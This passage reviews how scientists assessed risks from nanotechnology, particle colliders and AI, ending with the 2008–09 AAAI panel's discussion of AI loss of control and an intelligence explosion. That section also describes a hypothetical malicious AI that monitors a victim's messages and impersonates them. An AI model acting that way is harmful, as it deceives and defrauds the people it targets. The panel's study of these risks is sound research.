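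Abbott and colleagues conclude that the guidelines had "little direct regulatory impact" because the technology still did not exist. They also credit the guidelines with helping to build a strong ethical consensus against autonomous replicators. That credit seems too generous, since the NASA study is their only example and people had other reasons not to want machines that might destroy the biosphere.

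Foresight made the most progress in Congress. Freitas and Merkle report in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) that Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, testified to the House Science Committee in April 2003 and then advised on amendments to a nanotechnology bill. The amended bill drew on the guidelines. It ordered a study of whether the country needed standards for, among other things, self-replicating machines, their release into nature and the encryption of their instructions. The House passed the bill overwhelmingly in May.

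Freitas and Merkle complain that the final law called only for a study of the technical feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". This was a strange choice, since chemists could already get molecules to arrange themselves. But the law, now in *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 7506*, also orders a one-time study of the need for standards, guidelines or strategies for responsible development. Self-replicating machines remained on that study's list of subjects.

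*A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of federal nanotechnology research by the National Research Council, the working arm of the US national academies, dealt with both questions. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how well molecular manufacturing would work, and it suggested funding experiments to find out. On responsible development, it mostly discussed the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Foresight's concerns made it into a federal statute, which most advocacy groups don't achieve, but they led to another publication rather than a rule.

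### Fat fingers and federal money

While Congress was finishing the law, Drexler was arguing in public with Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley was also a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced their four letters in the trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*.

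Smalley had argued in 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold whole molecules in the right position and let them react. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes, the cell's own molecular machines, work without fingers.

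Smalley objected that enzymes work in water and cannot make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology depends on. If Drexler had in mind some other chemistry that was as precise as an enzyme but worked without water, Smalley wrote, he should describe it. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors and positioning devices to bring molecules together, and precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules would never meet. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually not the intended one.

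Drexler and Smalley disagreed mainly about how much control over a reaction position alone provides. Drexler thought engineers could find enough reactions that could be controlled this way, whereas Smalley expected there to be very few. Only laboratory work could settle this, and neither man had done an experiment that did. An essay in The New Atlantis (2004), sympathetic to Drexler, argued that nobody had sustained a scientific case against him. That is fair with regard to Smalley's "fingers" objection, but the burden of proof was on Drexler because he was the one proposing to build something.

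Both men also had interests beyond the chemistry. Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler accused him of trying to calm the public with false claims of impossibility, and said this would expose scientists to a backlash. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, a study of the debate, Kaplan and Radin (2011) describe the question of whose research counts as nanotechnology as highly political, with consequences for funding and legislation.

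The debate appeared on 1 December 2003. Two days later the U.S. *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* became law, authorising about $3.7 billion over four years. The New Atlantis argued that politicians thought they were investing in Drexler's vision. Most federal research money went instead to nanomaterials, electronics and other work that scientists could already do.

As a result, the guidelines applied to almost nobody. NIH could withhold grants, but an agency that did not fund work on replicators had no such power over people who might build them. Agencies that funded nanotube research had little reason to attach rules about runaway machines, because doing so would have drawn attention to a danger that leading scientists called imaginary.

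There was also no single profession to take over the job. The physicist Jones (2011), in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, argues that nanotechnology should not be seen as the emergence of a new scientific field. Chemists, physicists and materials scientists had begun using the same word, but they kept their own societies and journals. The word was also hard to define. The Foresight Institute joined the American advisory group to the International Organization for Standardization's committee on nanotechnology in 2005, and *Foresight's Standards for Molecular Nanosystems* reports that after three years the committee still had not ratified a definition of "nanotechnology".

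### The British academies look at particles

In 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation, wanted a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. That June, the British government asked the Royal Society (the national academy of science) and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology as a whole. Their review only partly fits the definition of a self-review, because a government commissioned it.

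Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, chaired the working group, which was much broader than the one at Monterey. It included physicists and chemists who worked at the nanoscale, a specialist in occupational lung disease, a psychologist who studied public attitudes to risk, the philosopher Onora O'Neill, the environmentalist Jonathon Porritt and the chair of the National Consumer Council. The group took evidence from campaigners and companies, and commissioned a survey in which only 29% of British respondents said they had heard of nanotechnology.

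The academies published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* in July 2004. They found no evidence that self-replicating machines were likely in the foreseeable future and gave the idea little space. They also saw no case for a general moratorium, since most nanotechnologies posed no new risks. They were concerned instead about free particles and fibres, which people might inhale or which might get into soil and water. They thought carbon nanotubes deserved special attention because they resemble asbestos in shape.

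The academies made 21 recommendations to bodies that already had the power to carry them out. They advised factories and laboratories to treat manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes as if they were hazardous. They wanted regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, and independent scientists to assess such ingredients before companies put them in consumer products. They also called for a research centre on toxicity and exposure, at a cost of £5–6 million a year for ten years.

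The warning about nanotubes soon gained support. In 2008 a team led by researchers in Edinburgh injected long carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice and saw inflammation and scarring like that caused by long asbestos fibres. Short or tangled nanotubes did not have this effect, which showed that shape mattered. Because the nanotubes were injected, the experiment could not show how many a worker would inhale. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans.

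### What the government did with the advice

In its reply of February 2005, the government welcomed the review and agreed that the research was needed, but declined to create the centre or set aside money for it. Officials instead set up a group to coordinate research and expected scientists to compete for ordinary grants.

The academies had asked for independent checks on progress after two and five years. The Council for Science and Technology, a government advisory body, carried out the first in 2007. It praised the government for talking to the public and working with other countries, but found that Britain had spent only about £3 million in five years on research into the toxicology and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. That is about £600,000 a year, roughly a tenth of what the academies had recommended. Without the follow-up, the government could have kept citing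 its coordination group as evidence of action.

Much of the remaining advice concerned chemicals and consumer products, for which the European Union wrote the rules. The table shows what happened to the main recommendations.

| Advice in 2004 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Pay for a dedicated research centre | The British government declined |
| Treat nanoparticles as new substances in chemicals law | Since January 2020 EU law has required specific data on nanoforms, but it does not treat them as new substances |
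| Have independent scientists assess ingredients before sale | Since 2013 companies have had to notify the European Commission before selling many cosmetics with nanomaterials, and it can ask its scientific committee for an opinion |
| Name nanoparticles in lists of ingredients | The EU has required this for cosmetics since 2013 and for food since 2014 |
| Keep free nanoparticles out of environmental clean-up until research shows that the benefits outweigh the risks | Britain observed an informal moratorium for some years, while American contractors went ahead |

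The change in chemicals law took the longest. The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, came into force in 2007 and made companies register the substances they sold and supply safety data. It identified a substance by its chemistry, without reference to particle size, so a company could register titanium dioxide with tests on ordinary powder and also sell it as nanoparticles. In 2018 the European Commission amended the technical annexes. Companies now have to describe the size, shape and surface treatment of each nanoform, or group of similar nanoforms, and show that their safety data apply to it. The duty still covers only substances that a company makes or imports in quantities of at least a tonne a year, which is a large amount for nanotubes.

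The academies share the credit for this with EU scientific committees, which were giving similar advice. In 2008 the Commission was still saying that existing law covered the risks in principle. The European Parliament disagreed in a resolution of April 2009 and pressed for specific rules. The British review made an early and respectable case, but turning part of it into law took a legislature and more than a decade. Its record on adoption is still better than Foresight's. The academies had a government waiting for their answer, and they wrote about products that regulators could already measure.

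### Asking companies to volunteer

While governments updated the law, they asked companies to report voluntarily what they were making and what they knew about its safety. Britain's environment department ran its scheme from September 2006 to September 2008 and received only about a dozen submissions, including a couple from universities.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried the same thing from January 2008 to December 2009. It offered a basic programme, in which companies sent in data they already had, and an in-depth one, in which they would develop new data. According to Abbott and colleagues, 31 companies reported on 132 materials in the basic programme, and four joined the in-depth one. The EPA estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the American market. Many of the reports it received contained nothing about hazards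 or workers' exposure.

The companies had little to gain from reporting, and they did not know how the agency would use their data. Reporting might also attract regulators, campaigners or journalists. Some companies were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, or did not want them to. Shapiro's model would predict this outcome, because the premium for taking part was close to zero.

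Codes of conduct had the same problem. In 2008 the Royal Society, an investment firm and two British nanotechnology networks launched the Responsible NanoCode. Its seven broad principles included making a company's board responsible for nanotechnology and protecting workers. Companies were to comply or explain why they had not, but the code had no specific standards that an auditor could check. To avoid conflicts of interest, the organisers refused money from businesses involved in commercial nanotechnology. When the recession reduced public and charitable funding, the project had no central organisation to keep it going, and it languished. Few people had heard of the European Commission's own research code, also from 2008, and its principles were too general to put into practice.

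The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense produced a more practical document, the Nano Risk Framework, in 2007. It set out six steps for companies, from describing a material to reviewing the decision later. By March 2011 people had downloaded it about 10,000 times, and the International Organization for Standardization based a standard on it that year. Abbott and colleagues nevertheless found little public information about whether it had changed what companies did. They found no significant monitoring or strong incentives to comply in any of the eleven voluntary nanotechnology arrangements they examined, including Foresight's.

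American nanotube makers became much more cooperative when the EPA required safety tests. When the agency merely asked companies to develop new safety data, only four offered to do so. The EPA already had legal power over new chemicals, and it adopted a policy of requiring a 90-day inhalation study for each new carbon nanotube product. In March 2010 twelve companies formed the NanoSafety Consortium for Carbon, which proposed joint tests on representative materials and promised to publish the results, favourable or not. They wanted to avoid the expense of testing every product separately. In January 2017 the EPA made reporting compulsory for many nanoscale materials, although companies had to hand over only information they already had or could reasonably obtain.

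## Particle colliders: safety reviews written to reassure

Regulators could ask nanotube makers to test their products on animals first, but physicists can't run a small trial of a new particle collider, because the accident some people fear would destroy the planet the first time it happened. The laboratories that build colliders have therefore asked physicists to use theory and astronomy to determine whether the machines are safe. These reviews responded to public alarm, and each concluded that the collider was safe.

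A collider steers two beams of fast particles into each other, which concentrates energy in a tiny volume. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, collides protons and sometimes lead nuclei at much higher energies. People feared three events:

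- Strangelets: a collision might make a speck of "strange matter", a hypothetical substance rich in a heavier kind of quark, which could convert every nucleus it touched until it had consumed the Earth.
- Vacuum decay: if empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent collision might start a bubble of the stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything.
- Microscopic black holes: a collision might create a tiny black hole that stayed in the Earth and grew.

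### Who asked, and who answered

The strangelet scare began with an attempt to calm fears about black holes. In 1999 readers of *Scientific American* wrote to ask whether RHIC might make black holes, and the magazine asked the physicist Frank Wilczek to reply. As Johnson (2016) recounts in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, Wilczek dismissed black holes and then raised strangelets, which he compared to the substance that freezes the oceans in Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. He called a strangelet disaster implausible too, but journalists took an interest.

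Brookhaven's director then convened a committee that included Wilczek. Another member, Robert Jaffe, said in an interview that the director thought ignoring even an absurd safety question would damage the laboratory's reputation too much. But Jaffe also recognized that appointing a panel made people think there must be a problem.

CERN's management commissioned both LHC reviews. Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) wrote the first, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, and Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) wrote the second, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*.

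| Review | Commissioned by | Members |
|---|---|---|
| RHIC, 1999 | Brookhaven's director | Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss, Frank Wilczek |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN's management | Jean-Paul Blaizot, John Iliopoulos, Jes Madsen, Graham Ross, Peter Sonderegger, Hans Specht (only Sonderegger worked at CERN) |
| LHC, 2008 | CERN's management | John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev, Urs Wiedemann (all but Tkachev listed only CERN) |

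Scientific societies became involved only at the end, when they endorsed the 2008 review. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* names three: the American Physical Society, through the executive committee of its particle physics division; the particle and nuclear physics section of the German Physical Society; and Britain's Institute of Physics, which also published the review in one of its journals. These societies could judge the physics, but many of the particle physicists among their members presumably also wanted the LHC's data.

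### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some carry far more energy than any collider can supply. When one hits a nucleus, the collision is much like those in a collider. Physicists can therefore estimate how many such collisions have already happened and check whether the objects the rays hit still exist.

The argument works best for vacuum decay. A bubble of decayed vacuum would spread wherever it started, so collisions in distant space count too. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees counted the relevant collisions in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us by now. They found about $10^{47}$ at RHIC's energies, while RHIC would make about $2 \times 10^{11}$ in ten years. In the revised Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues divided RHIC's collisions by the number of natural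 ones and put the chance of RHIC triggering vacuum decay below $2 \times 10^{-36}$.

To assess the risk from strangelets, they looked at the Moon. It has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, and both cosmic rays and lunar rock contain iron. Over five billion years, about $10^{28}$ iron nuclei have struck iron on the Moon with at least the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter.

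Ellis and colleagues made a similar count for the LHC. About $5 \times 10^{-14}$ cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of $5 \times 10^{18}$ square centimetres and is about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old, so the total is

$$5 \times 10^{-14} \times 5 \times 10^{18} \times 1.4 \times 10^{17} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{22}.$$

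About $10^{17}$ collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two main detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme roughly a hundred thousand times.

### Fast particles and slow ones

The comparison has a gap, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving fast. In a collider the beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the products can be slow. A fast strangelet might break up in lunar rock before it could convert anything, and a fast, uncharged black hole would fly straight through the Earth. The survival of the Moon and the Earth might therefore show only that fast strangelets and black holes are harmless.

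Three physicists at CERN, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, tried to close this gap for strangelets in 1999. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space and sometimes leave slow debris. Any long-lived strangelets in that debris would end up in new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits how often strangelets could be destroying stars.

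The two groups found gaps in each other's evidence. The Moon provides no evidence about strangelets if they form only in collisions between gold nuclei and only at rest, and supernovae provide none if strangelets survive for more than a ten-millionth of a second but decay before a star forms. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further gaps but noted that they did not affect the theoretical case against strangelets.

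Jaffe and colleagues considered that theoretical case the stronger one. A disaster would need strange matter to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it to last, a collision to produce such a lump, and the lump to have a negative charge, because a positive lump would repel ordinary nuclei. The group had separate reasons to doubt each condition, so several lines of reasoning would all have to be wrong for a disaster to happen.

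### The black-hole argument changes twice

In 1999 the Brookhaven committee dismissed the risk of black holes because gravity between particles is very weak. It estimated that gravity's effects at RHIC would be about $10^{-22}$ times as strong as the nuclear force. In 2001 several theorists pointed out that gravity could be much stronger at very short distances if space has hidden extra dimensions. One of them, Steven Giddings, suggested that the LHC might make a black hole every second.

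CERN's 2003 reviewers accepted that possibility and gave a new reason not to worry. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes radiate energy, so ones this small would evaporate almost at once. But nobody had observed this radiation. A year later William Unruh, whose work had supported Hawking's prediction, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it remained an open question whether real black holes radiate. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for them not to.

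*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) criticises CERN for replacing one safety argument with another as theory changed, but accepts that this does not make the LHC dangerous. The criticism is a fair warning about the confidence expressed in 1999. The replacements also suggest that the reviewers were willing to drop an argument once it looked weak, which they might not have done if they had only wanted to reassure the public.

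For the 2008 review, Giddings and Mangano asked what would happen if the black holes did not evaporate (*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, 2008). Charged black holes are easy to rule out as a danger, because the Earth and the Sun would stop even fast ones and both have survived, but neutral ones are harder to rule out.

Giddings and Mangano first calculated how quickly a neutral black hole trapped in the Earth would grow. If space and time together have seven or more dimensions, it would take billions of years to do any harm. With five dimensions, according to the law professor Eric Johnson in *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the minimum time was only 300,000 years, which they considered uncomfortably short.

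They therefore looked for objects dense enough to stop a fast neutral black hole, and found two candidates, neutron stars and white dwarfs, which are the collapsed remains of dead stars. If cosmic rays made dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago. Neutron stars were inconclusive because their magnetic fields slow incoming cosmic rays too much. Some white dwarfs have the same problem, but Giddings and Mangano identified eight with suitable masses, ages and magnetic fields. Because these eight would stop even fast black holes, their survival is also evidence about the slow ones a collider might make.

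Ellis and colleagues also had years of data from RHIC by then. RHIC had collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and the results supported the assumptions behind the Moon argument. They also fitted a model in which particles emerge as if from a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of a strangelet forming there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. (This evidence came from running the machine people had been worried about, so it was no help to anyone deciding in 1999.)

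### How small a risk is small enough?

Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked whether the risk figures in the first reviews were low enough, even if they were correct. According to the first version of the Brookhaven review, the Moon's survival left "a comfortable margin of error" even on cautious assumptions. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) calculated that under the most cautious of those assumptions, the evidence allowed a risk of up to about one in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth.

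Kent later suggested how the reviewers might have misled themselves. Let $n$ be the number of dangerous strangelets that RHIC should be expected to make. On their most cautious assumptions the Moon would have suffered about $10^4 n$ of them, so its chance of surviving is

$$e^{-10^4 n}.$$

If $n$ is 1, the Moon had practically no chance of surviving, so its survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if $n$ is one in 10,000, the Moon had a 37% chance of surviving, so its survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

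Kent then multiplied each limit by the world's population, about six billion at the time. Dar and colleagues had put the ten-year risk below $2 \times 10^{-8}$, which allows for up to 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would have approved a physics experiment certain to kill 120 people. British rules on radioactive waste were meant to keep the yearly chance of killing a handful of people below one in a million. To be equally strict about killing everyone, a regulator would need a limit of about $10^{-15}$ a year, or far lower if future generations count.

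De Rújula called it absurd to multiply the limit by the population. Kent's calculation is a legitimate way to judge whether a limit is reassuring on its own, but it doesn't predict deaths. As Kent himself stressed, the true risk could be anything below the limit, including zero. He also left the theoretical arguments aside. His criticism shows that the astronomical evidence of 1999 could not justify the reassurance by itself, and that excellent physicists had misjudged what their own figures meant.

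The Brookhaven reviewers revised their paper in response in May 2000. They deleted the comforting phrase, tightened their limits tenfold, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. But their weakest limit still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003. He understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly based on that version, and he knew of no effort to seek approval again.

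### The chance that the argument is wrong

Kent took the calculations as given. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what follows if they might contain a mistake. Let $X$ be the catastrophe and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A).$$

A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if its reasoning holds. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe would happen if it is. Then

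$$P(X) = 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The real risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Refining the calculation until that figure falls to $10^{-20}$ would barely reduce the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from the second term.

A second argument helps much more. If it is independent of the first and equally reliable, the chance that both fail is $10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6}$. If the other figures stay the same, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. This is why Ord and colleagues praised the 2008 black-hole paper, in which the argument from white dwarfs is needed only if the arguments about evaporation and electric charge both fail. But arguments that share some physics are never fully independent.

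Two estimates help in judging whether one in a thousand is a reasonable guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. They also count about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

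They could also point to a flaw in the safety argument. In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

The formula's weak point is $P(X \mid \text{not } A)$, which nobody knows how to estimate. A mistake in a safety paper does not make strangelets more likely to exist, and physicists have so far repaired each known gap without changing the conclusion. That is some reason to think the probability is small, but a few successful repairs can't show that it is one in a million. Ord and colleagues concluded that the 2008 review should not be the final assessment, and suggested that future assessments include a "red team" whose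 job is to argue that the danger is real.

### What outsiders could check

The reviewers published their assumptions and numbers, so outsiders could redo the calculations. Johnson, who is not a physicist, tried to reproduce one of Kent's figures from the Brookhaven paper and couldn't. He wrote to Kent, who found that he had mistakenly doubled the risk and corrected the error in 2015. The AAAI panel reported in 2009 that scientists were generally comfortable, which gave outsiders far less to check.

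The physicists also answered critics by name. In August 2008 the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that some black holes might harm the Earth while sparing white dwarfs, and proposed that CERN raise the LHC's power gradually. Giddings and Mangano published a reply within 19 days. CERN's safety page names Plaga and another critic, Otto Rössler, and gives the case against each. Rees had complained in a 2003 book that the RHIC theorists seemed to want to reassure the public more than to analyse the risk objectively, but he called the 2008 review excellent and said there was no risk. His earlier criticism makes his approval count for more than most of the endorsements CERN collected.

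The LHC could test some predictions that followed from the reasoning. Ellis and colleagues wrote that the first thousand collisions of lead nuclei would allow an initial check of the furnace model. In 2011, CERN reported that the early data had confirmed the main assumptions behind its strangelet argument.

The reviews were weaker on independence. The president of CERN's Council, which represents its member governments, asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee for a second opinion on the 2008 review. Five of the committee's 20 members, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the review in detail. All 20 came from outside CERN, but the committee was the Council's own advisory body.

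The wording also became stronger at each higher level of CERN. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", and Ellis and colleagues wrote of "no conceivable danger". The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* ruled out danger "of whatever kind". Days before the first beam, CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, said in a press release (CERN, 2008) that any suggestion of risk was "pure fiction". The press release made the strongest claim and included very little of the reasoning.

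A good safety argument for one machine may not cover the next. The policy committee warned that the white-dwarf argument would need more work before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) took up that work in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, which considers a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy. By contrast, according to Johnson, Brookhaven had by 2016 upgraded RHIC and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

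## The AAAI panel of 2008–09: what it asked, found and published

In 2008, Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and the president of AAAI, asked a group of AI researchers where AI might lead over the long term, including whether people could lose control of it, and what researchers could usefully do in advance. Their task was much broader than that of the physicists' collider reviews, which each covered one machine and a short list of possible disasters.

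He was partly responding to outsiders. In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said computer scientists would eventually have to make some sort of statement, because technology enthusiasts and people worried about intelligent machines were becoming more vocal. Much of the talk went back to a 1965 argument by the British statistician I. J. Good, which the blog post *Imagining the Singularity in 1965…* (2009) quotes. Good imagined a machine that could far outdo any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, it could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. This "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later called the upheaval the Singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected it to make people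 richer and longer-lived, while others found it frightening.

### Twenty-five researchers and a broad brief

Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University co-chaired the panel. Its 25 members, including the chairs, were almost all AI researchers, such as Sebastian Thrun, who had led the team behind Stanley, a self-driving car that won a desert race in 2005. Campbell (2009) wrote in *Smart machines*, a report for New Scientist, that the panel also included ethical and legal scholars. Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edwina Rissland, who studied AI and law, came closest to fitting this description. Wallach and Allen (2009) noted in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that nobody from machine ethics, a small field that studies how to build machines that behave morally, had attended the panel's meeting. They had just published a book about the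 field.

The members talked by phone and email for several months from mid-2008, then met at Asilomar on the weekend of 21–22 February 2009. AAAI names 19 attendees in a photograph on its website. The chairs wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" for reflection. The panel met in private, whereas the biologists who met there in 1975 had invited journalists.

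In its published instructions, AAAI asked Horvitz and Selman's panel to consider the prospect of computers matching or surpassing human abilities, and to respond to concerns about loss of control. It also asked the panel to consider the value of writing guidelines for research, and of policies that might "constrain or bias" how autonomous systems behave. After reading the newspaper story, the blogger who quoted Good had not thought the conference sounded very interesting, but was impressed after reading the instructions.

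### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

David McAllester, who led a computer science institute in Chicago, chaired the subgroup on loss of control. AAAI's website gives the subgroup's name as "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", but Horvitz and Selman left out "Guidelines" in the interim report of August 2009. The panel reviewed other people's attempts to write principles for autonomous machines, some similar to the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, but proposed no guidelines for researchers.

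Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The panel's members still agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Verifying a system means showing in advance that it will stay within certain limits, for example that a robot arm will always stop if someone touches it. Engineers can test only some of the situations the arm might meet, so they would like a proof that covers all of them.

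Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish its possible forms. A simple model shows why this was worth doing. Suppose the first machine to design its own successor achieves an improvement of 10 units on some scale of ability, and each later improvement is $r$ times the one before. If $r$ is less than 1, the total improvement can never exceed

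$$10 + 10r + 10r^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-r},$$

which is 20 when $r$ is 0.5 and 100 when $r$ is 0.9. If $r$ is 1 or more, there is no limit. Each machine designs a better one in all these cases, as Good supposed, but the results are very different. Nobody on the panel could have known the value of $r$, or how long each step would take.

The panel suggested research into how likely an intelligence explosion was. It also suggested outreach to tell the public about the "low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explain why scientists were comfortable. The members wanted to teach people about AI's benefits, too, and turn attention to shorter-term problems. Someone can consistently think an event is improbable and still want a better estimate of its likelihood. But if experts ask the public to share their confidence, they need to explain what it is based on.

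### Criminals, handovers and sympathetic machines

Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on shorter-term problems. Its members wanted more research on using AI to protect privacy, so that companies could personalize services while learning less about their users. They were also interested in how people and machines could share a task. When an automated system reaches its limits, a person has to take over smoothly, which is difficult without knowing what the system was doing or why. The subgroup therefore wanted machines that could explain their reasoning, goals and how uncertain they were.

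The panel was most worried about criminals. Malicious software might learn a great deal about someone over a long period and then secretly use what it had learned. Campbell's example is a virus that monitors a victim's messages, voice and bank details on a smartphone, then impersonates the victim with little help from the thieves. Most researchers thought they could build such a virus themselves, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University said that if they could, criminals could too.

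Horvitz and Selman knew of no criminal who had used AI in this way, but they recommended starting work on security, cryptography and intrusion detection before any evidence appeared. The panel was more willing to act early on this danger than on loss of control, and had some reason to be, because criminals already existed and the necessary techniques were nearly ready.

The subgroup on ethics and law, led by David Waltz of Columbia University, considered who would be liable if an autonomous system did something harmful that nobody had foreseen. Its members also discussed systems that might make or advise on serious decisions, such as choosing a medical treatment or aiming a weapon. The New York Times reported that the researchers thought robots able to kill on their own already existed or soon would. Horvitz and Selman did not recommend any limits on such robots.

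The members also discussed machines that seem to care about people but have no feelings. Horvitz had recently demonstrated a voice-based medical system of this kind. When a mother told it that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." A doctor later told him that responding with sympathy was a great idea, because doctors had no time to do it. The subgroup wanted more research on such systems and more involvement from ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars, few of whom were on the panel.

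Other researchers were already writing rules. Wallach and Allen's *Three Human-Centric Laws for Robots* (2009) describes a proposal that David Woods of Ohio State University and Robin Murphy of Texas A&M published that summer. The proposal's first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards. Another requires a smooth transfer of control, which the AAAI panel had treated as a subject for research. Someone would still have had to write the standards, but a hospital or an army could have made such a law a condition of buying a robot.

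### Looking for the rationale

Horvitz and Selman gave almost no argument for the panel's scepticism in the interim report, which is only a few pages long. The best clues to the panel's reasoning come from a one-hour public session on 15 July 2009 at IJCAI, an international AI conference in Pasadena. According to Campbell, panel members said they unanimously considered human-level AI possible in principle, but their estimates of when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most doubted there would be an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future because no existing project seemed likely to lead to a system that could improve itself. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University pointed out that much AI research aimed at systems good at one narrow task.

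This argument was reasonable for the next few years but much weaker for the long term, because somebody could start such a project at any time and the most optimistic estimate put human-level AI in 2029. It also had little to do with large-scale loss of control, which would not require self-improving machines. The New York Times reports that the scientists mentioned computer worms and viruses that nobody could eradicate and that had therefore reached a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. Horvitz told New Scientist that people were close to creating systems too complex and opaque to understand. Both problems showed that people could lose some control of computers without an intelligence explosion, though neither was a catastrophe.

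The words "low likelihood" also mean little without a period of time. If the chance of a disaster is 0.5% a year, it is unlikely to happen next year. Over 50 years, however, the chance that it happens at least once is

$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 0.22,$$

or more than one in five. The 0.5% is invented, because the panel published neither a probability nor a period.

The word "overall" also obscured a sharp disagreement. In *The Singularity*, Fortnow (2009) described a conversation with McAllester, who thought the singularity would definitely happen eventually and might come within a couple of decades. McAllester expected people to be able to talk easily with computers first, followed by an "AI chain reaction" in which a computer makes a better version of itself and the new version does the same. Fortnow, a computer scientist, disagreed because he believed human self-awareness and reasoning are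 beyond any machine.

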